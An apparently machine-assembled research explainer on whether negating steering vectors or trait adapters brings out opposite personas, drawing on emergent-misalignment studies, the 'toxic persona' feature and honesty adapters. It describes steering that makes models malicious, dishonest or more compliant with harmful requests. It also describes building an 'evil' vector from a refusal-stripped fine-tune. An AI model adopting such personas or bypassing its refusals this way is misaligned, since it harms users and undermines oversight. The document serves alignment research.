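*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) tries to separate such components by training a small autoencoder on steering vectors that expresses each one as a sum of a few basis vectors with non-negative weights. If one of the basis vectors corresponds to the trait, researchers could steer with it alone. A simpler check is to rewrite both sets of examples in the same tone, length and format, rebuild the vector, and compare positive and negative steering again.

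## Does a sign flip show that an opposite persona can be reached by prompts or training?

A sign flip alone does not show this, because a vector can reverse a trait score even if neither prompts nor training could bring out an opposite persona. The evidence is much stronger if subtracting the vector produces the contrary trait in coherent text, across many situations, and the result resembles a character that researchers have prompted or trained separately. Experiments with trained adapters come closest to meeting these conditions. In work on misaligned personas, subtraction seems mainly to restore the model's default behaviour.

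### Four steps from a reversed score to a persona

The argument makes four claims, and each goes further than the one before.

| Claim | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The score reverses | Scores at both signs on the same inputs | Almost any vector reverses a score at a small enough coefficient |
| The output shows the contrary trait | A separate score for that trait | The original trait disappears and nothing replaces it |
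| The trait belongs to a coherent character | Tests in many situations, including long conversations | The change affects only one kind of question, or the model can no longer keep up any character |
| Prompts or training can reach the character | The same behaviour without steering | Steering produces activations that ordinary text and training do not |

Many experiments report only that the trait score reverses when the coefficient's sign is flipped. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes vectors built from replies that exhibit a trait minus replies that suppress it, and says only that a negative coefficient suppresses the trait. Kelkar and colleagues' sycophancy result fits suppression, since their steered model agreed with users less often but still confirmed true facts.

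A persona is also more than a contrary trait. A contrarian persona should dispute a user's facts, find fault with the user's plans and resist suggestions about an essay, and it should still do so after twenty turns. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a shift towards a harmful character from a general loss of the model's ability to keep characters apart. Either could produce bad answers on a questionnaire.

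Researchers could check whether a steered model can still play different characters by asking it the same questions in several other roles. If its answers still differ between roles as they did before steering, that ability is intact. A very strong inverse persona might override the requested roles, but then its answers should stay consistent from one run to the next.

Enough training can produce almost any character, so the claim about training needs to be more specific. The Waluigi effect implies a more interesting version, that the opposite character takes unusually little training. Testing this would require comparing the number of examples needed for the opposite character with the number needed for an unrelated character of similar complexity. None of the experiments below makes that comparison.

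### Trained adapters that work in reverse

The strongest evidence comes from *Persona Cartography*, which changes a model's weights instead of its activations. For each of the Big Five traits, the researchers trained one low-rank adapter to amplify the trait and another to suppress it. Researchers can scale these compact weight changes much as they scale a steering vector:

new weights = original weights + α × adapter

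Each of the ten adapters shifted its target trait in Llama-3.1-8B, both on a questionnaire and in a judge's ratings of free text, usually with little loss of capability.

The researchers then compared negated adapters with adapters trained for the opposite end of the trait. In eight-turn conversations, they gave Gemma-3-27B problems it couldn't solve, which tends to make this model sound frustrated and desperate. The neuroticism amplifier increased the frustration and the suppressor reduced it. Negating either adapter (α = −1) made it act much like the other.

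This result bears directly on whether training can reach what a sign flip produces, because ordinary training had separately produced the suppressor. The negated suppressor is more informative because it makes the model show more of a definite behaviour, frustration, whereas a calmer model might only have lost its frustration.

Other tests suggest that the adapters change more than questionnaire answers. Reducing agreeableness made Llama comply with harmful requests more often, whereas an adapter that only made the model less compliant should have lowered the rate. The increase fits a broader change of character, since a character who cares less about other people might well help with harmful requests.

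The adapters' weights are also somewhat opposed. The researchers treated all the weight changes in each adapter as one long vector, and every amplifier's vector had a negative cosine similarity with its suppressor's. Along the four directions in which the adapters differed most, each amplifier and its suppressor lay on opposite sides of the original model.

However, the training method builds in some of this opposition. One stage uses preference training, which shows the model two replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The standard loss is

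loss = −log σ(β × [r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where σ turns any number into a probability, β is a constant, and r is the log of how much more probable the model has made a reply since training began. At the start, both values of r are 0, and the gradient of the loss is

−(β/2) × gradient of [log P(preferred) − log P(rejected)]

If two adapters start from the same point and train on the same pairs, but with the labels swapped for one of them, this gradient changes sign exactly. Their first updates are then opposites, whatever the trait is and however the model represents it. Later updates may not be opposites, so finding that the finished adapters behave like opposites is still informative.

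The choice of rejected replies mattered. The researchers found that using a separate teacher model to write both replies in each pair helped amplifiers and suppressors move traits in opposite directions. With other kinds of pairs, the adapters did not fall on opposite sides of the original model in the same way. This matches the earlier conclusion that subtracting a steering vector moves a model towards whatever the negative examples contain.

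*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished draft, reports a similar dependence in 134 adapters for a 4-billion-parameter model. After training on contrasting pairs, adapters for opposite ends of a trait had an average cosine similarity of −0.08, compared with 0.24 for adapters at the same end. Updates from a further stage, in which the model imitated its own in-character writing, had a similarity of 0.12 for opposite ends. The draft attributes this to a first-person style that all the adapters learned.

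A shared component like this prevents a negated amplifier from being identical to a suppressor. If the amplifier is c + t and the suppressor is c − t, where t is the change in the trait and c is the change that training makes to every adapter, then the negated amplifier is −c − t. It has the same trait change as the suppressor, but its shared component has the opposite sign, so the two differ by 2c.

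If c and t are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the amplifier and the suppressor is

(|c|² − |t|²) / (|c|² + |t|²)

If the shared part c has length 1 and the trait part t has length 2, the similarity is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. A negative similarity means that the trait part is larger than the shared part. The adapters are exact opposites only if the similarity is −1.

*Persona Cartography* gives direct evidence that c is not zero. A control adapter trained on instructions not to vary any of the five traits changed how often Llama apologised after a user wrongly challenged its answer, and the change was almost as large as the agreeableness amplifier's. The paper also found a direction that separated the original model from all ten trait adapters. Shifting the adapters along this direction was meant to improve them but removed the trait, so the shared part may not be easy to separate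 from the trait.

Two more differences limit how far the adapter results apply to steering vectors. An adapter multiplies each activation by a matrix, so its change varies with the input, and it can succeed on inputs where a fixed vector pushes the wrong way. Also, the evidence that a negated adapter closely matches one trained for the opposite trait comes mainly from single traits, whereas an inverse persona reverses several at once.

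Reversing all five traits at once could hurt a small model's performance. When the researchers combined five adapters in Llama, they judged that performance would probably hold steady up to a combined scale of about 2. One adapter at full strength counts as roughly 1, so all five would total about 5. Larger models seemed to lose much less performance.

### Does subtracting a misaligned persona create an opposite?

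Ordinary training can bring out a harmful persona. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong car-repair advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and picked out 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad data. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They call the strongest the "toxic persona" feature.

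The researchers call this feature a persona for reasons beyond its effect on one score. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it responds to attempts to bypass a model's rules, especially prompts that give the model a new character to play. Adding the feature to GPT-4o made the model reply like a comically evil character. A reasoning model that the researchers had rewarded for writing insecure code also sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning.

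Wang and colleagues tested the two signs on different starting models, although the steering results look like bidirectional control. Adding the feature made the normal GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made versions that bad data had already misaligned less so. In both cases, they used the strongest coefficient that kept incoherent replies to 10% or less.

The misalignment score counts replies that show malicious intent or promote illegal or unethical acts, so it does not distinguish an ordinary helpful reply from an extraordinarily selfless one. The results with negative coefficients therefore show that subtracting the vector suppressed misalignment, not that it produced an opposite persona. Since the models were ordinary assistants before the training that made them misaligned, the simplest explanation is that subtraction returned them to something like that default.

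In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found much the same in four open-weight models. The table shows some of their results as the percentage of replies that were misaligned but coherent.

| Model and feature | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, misaligned; "megalomaniacal declarations" subtracted | 17–28% | About 1% |
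| Llama 3.1 8B, misaligned; "assistant role claims" added | 23% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, misaligned; "polite uncertainty markers" added | 28% | 1.3% |

Models fine-tuned on good advice scored between 0% and 0.4%, so subtraction could hardly have lowered scores further on this measure. Adding features of the normal assistant worked about as well as subtracting a harmful one, which also suggests that the models were returning to the Assistant rather than moving past it to a new character.

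Vetter and colleagues found that a feature's power to misalign a normal model at one sign didn't predict its power to realign a misaligned model at the other. Neither the strongest feature in Qwen 2.5 nor the strongest in Gemma 2 consistently restored good behaviour across the three kinds of bad advice used in training.

To find an opposite persona, researchers would need to subtract the toxic persona feature from a normal model and test for behavior an ordinary assistant rarely shows, such as giving up an advantage to help a stranger. Evidence for the Waluigi effect would have to come from the reverse experiment, in which subtracting a feature of the normal assistant makes the toxic persona appear. Wang and colleagues produced that persona by adding its own feature, so their result doesn't show that subtracting a helpfulness feature would also produce it. When Lu and colleagues steered models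 away from the Assistant, harmful replies increased only slightly.

### When training reaches what steering reaches

Emergent misalignment is still good evidence that training and steering can lead to similar behaviour, and Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. They steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature and measured how well it predicted each fine-tuning dataset. Its predictions improved on every dataset of bad advice and got worse on almost every dataset of good advice. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the model's loss by strengthening this feature, which also brings out the rest of the persona.

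The same measurement could serve as an easy test for an opposite persona. Researchers could subtract a trait vector and check whether this makes replies written in the opposite character more probable than subtracting matched random vectors does. If so, training on such replies would have some tendency to move the model in that direction. If not, the sign flip probably has little to do with what training would produce.

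Even when steering with a feature has a powerful effect, training on text that activates the feature may not produce the same behaviour. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the harmful features. The top documents were often about villains, domination and manipulation. They turned human-written documents from these rankings into question-and-answer pairs, changing the text as little as possible, and fine-tuned three models on them.

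The models became incoherent more than misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in Gemma 3 27B, where 32% of replies were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on such documents, Gemma's misalignment rate reached 10.4%, with just under 10% of replies incoherent. New pairs based on random documents gave a misalignment rate of 4.0%, so the subject matter contributed as well as the format.

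Steering the normal Gemma 3 with its strongest feature produced a rate of 62%. So an activation change can produce far more of a behaviour than training on text chosen to match it, at least with 1,000 examples. But Vetter and colleagues reached 35% in the same model by fine-tuning on a dataset of misaligned advice, so training might still be able to reach 62%.

A direction extracted from a model that is already misaligned may describe something that the training created. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned training. A similar experiment for opposite personas would compute −v in the original model, train a copy on the opposite persona, and test whether the training moves activations along −v.

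Training can also undo the harmful persona quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The default character seems easy to recover, but these results are weak evidence of how easily training could produce a character that differs from the default in the opposite direction from the harmful persona.

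### Steering and prompting can lead to different places

A sign flip can produce behaviour that simple prompts do not. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) trained an adapter meant to make a model more honest at one sign and less honest at the other. The training used pairs of short prompts that described the model as honest or dishonest. Clark then tested the adapter on moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values, such as loyalty or self-interest.

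In one reasoning model, the adapter moved answers in opposite directions with positive and negative coefficients. But prompts telling the model to be honest and prompts telling it to be dishonest both shifted its answers slightly away from honesty, by the same amount, so the sign flip did not predict the effect of prompting in this case.

Clark's result doesn't show whether the model already had a dishonest persona that is hard to elicit or whether the adapter created the behaviour. Clark compared the adapter only with simple prompts, and a detailed character description might have produced the behaviour too. For persona archetypes, Bas and Novak found prompting more effective than steering, so neither method is consistently more effective.

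The symmetry is also partly a product of the method. The training loss rewards the adapter for shifting activations in opposite directions at +1 and −1, and penalises it if the answers don't change accordingly or the text becomes incoherent. Successful training shows that such an adapter exists, but not that the model already represented honesty and dishonesty as opposites.

The adapter seems to change more than honesty. In the smallest model, it altered a larger share of answers to control questions, such as sums and favourite colours, than of answers about honesty. The results also varied with the random seed used in training. When one sign worked better than the other on a question, the better sign usually depended on the seed, so unequal effects need not reflect a lasting bias in the model.

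Prompted and trained versions of a trait seem to be related inside a model. The draft on 134 adapters compared the activation change caused by a written character description with the change caused by an adapter trained from the same description. Their average cosine similarity was 0.60 for the same trait and 0.34 for different traits. A similarity of 0.60 is an angle of about 53°, so prompting and training still push the model in clearly different directions. Using the same descriptions for both may have inflated the similarity.

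Prompting and training can also differ in how long their effects last. In *Persona Cartography*, a system prompt lowered Llama's openness at first, but openness drifted back towards its usual level over 15 turns. A trained adapter kept it low throughout. A character that appears in the first reply to a prompt may be too unstable to count as a persona.

### How much should a sign flip change the estimate?

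Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much each kind of test is worth. Let H be the hypothesis that prompts or a modest amount of training can bring out a particular inverse persona. The probability of H after a model passes a test is

P(H | pass) = P(pass | H) × P(H) / [P(pass | H) × P(H) + P(pass | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose H has a 30% probability beforehand. A simple sign flip might occur 90% of the time if H is true and 70% of the time if it is false. The second figure is high because small coefficients, suppression and forced choices can all reverse a score without an inverse persona. After the sign flip, the probability of H is

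0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27/0.76 ≈ 36%

A stricter test might have a pass rate of 60% if H is true and 10% if it is false. The same calculation gives 0.18/0.25 = 72%.

| Test | Pass rate if H is true | Pass rate if H is false | P(H) after a pass | P(H) after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sign flip | 0.9 | 0.7 | 36% | 12.5% |
| Strict test | 0.6 | 0.1 | 72% | 16% |

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from experiments. The ratio of the two pass rates determines how far a pass should raise the estimate. It is about 1.3 for the simple sign flip and 6 for the strict test. The strict test is harder for a model with an inverse persona to pass, but a pass is much stronger evidence that the persona exists.

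The controls keep the false pass rate low. If weak controls let that rate rise from 10% to 30%, passing the strict test would raise the probability to only 46%.

Repeating the simple test doesn't solve the problem, because five similar sycophancy vectors may all reverse the score for the same reason, such as suppression. In that case, the last four add almost no evidence. If the five sign flips were independent, together they would raise the probability from 30% to about 60%.

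### What a strict test would involve

To test whether subtracting a sycophancy vector brings out a contrarian persona, researchers should choose the coefficients and decide what counts as a contrarian persona before they see the results. They would then steer the same model with both signs on the same prompts, including coefficients well beyond the smallest one with a visible effect.

The results should cover individual inputs as well as the average. Free-text replies vary by chance, so each prompt should be run several times with and without steering. An inverse persona should raise contrarianism on most prompts by more than this chance variation.

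The researchers would repeat everything with many matched random vectors, added at the same layer and token positions. For a group of several directions, they would use a random group with the same number of dimensions, a control that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* treats as mandatory. Vetter and colleagues made their control more demanding by drawing random features from the same shortlist as their chosen ones, so that both kinds had changed noticeably during misaligned training. The average best misalignment rate was at most 0.2% for the random features, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the chosen ones.

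The test also needs a limit on incoherence. Following the studies of misaligned personas, researchers might reject any coefficient that makes more than 10% of replies incoherent. This is safer than deleting only the incoherent replies. If steering made half of the replies incoherent, the rest could come from the easiest prompts and give a false impression of a coherent character.

A second score would measure contrarianism directly, for example by how often the model disputes a correct statement or objects to a sensible plan. A pass would require this score to rise above its unsteered level while sycophancy falls. If only sycophancy falls, the steering has suppressed it without producing contrarianism.

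Finally, they would compare the steered model with the same model prompted to play a contrarian, and with a copy fine-tuned on contrarian replies that weren't used to build the vector. They would test all three in new situations, such as factual disputes, requests for advice and long conversations. A judge would rate each reply on many traits without knowing which model wrote it.

The three sets of ratings should resemble each other more than they resemble ratings of other characters, such as a careful sceptic or a rude person who agrees with everything. Without this comparison, a high similarity would be hard to interpret, because any two models that stop flattering users will get somewhat similar ratings. The draft's similarity of 0.60 between prompted and trained traits is meaningful mainly because the figure for different traits is 0.34.

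Existing studies meet parts of this standard. *Persona Cartography* tests both signs, compares them with separately trained opposites, and uses a trained control adapter. Vetter and colleagues use random features and limit incoherence, but they don't score a contrary trait. The comparison with prompted characters is probably the easiest part to add, because it needs no further training.

### Why a failed negative coefficient proves little

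A model may fail to show a contrary trait under subtraction because the vector is poor. For example, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, couldn't use the usual method to build an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. That method requires the model to write evil replies as positive examples, and the model refused.

Zeng and colleagues then used examples written by a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be much more likely to comply. The vector from these examples produced a good deal of evil behaviour when they added it to the original model. The fine-tuned version also shows that training could bring out such behaviour in a model where the standard method had found no direction.

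This experiment used positive coefficients and no matched random vectors, so it can't show that the direction is specific to evil. Some steered replies still ended in refusal, because the model began to reason towards harmful content and then returned to its safety rules. A steering vector can therefore change activations even if later reasoning partly cancels the effect, and a test that looked only at final answers would miss this.

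In Clark's experiments, a steering vector computed directly from differences in activations had no effect on the model's answers to the moral dilemmas, but the trained adapter shifted many of them. If Clark had tried only the simpler vector, the model would have seemed impossible to steer on honesty.

Subtraction can also fail because the opposite persona does not lie along −v, which may happen when the negative examples are neutral. The model might still play the opposite persona well when prompted. A persona might also require changes at several layers, or a combination of traits that no single vector contains.

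In the Bayesian table, failing the simple test lowers the probability that an inverse persona is reachable from 30% to 12.5%. This large drop depends on assuming that the sign flip works 90% of the time when the persona is reachable. If poor vectors reduce the pass rates to 60% when the persona is reachable and 50% when it isn't, a failure lowers the probability only to about 26%.

Trying to produce the opposite persona directly would give better evidence against it. If detailed prompts failed to produce it, and fine-tuning the model on examples of it took as much data as training an unrelated character, then the model would have no special representation of the opposite persona, regardless of what happened at a negative coefficient.
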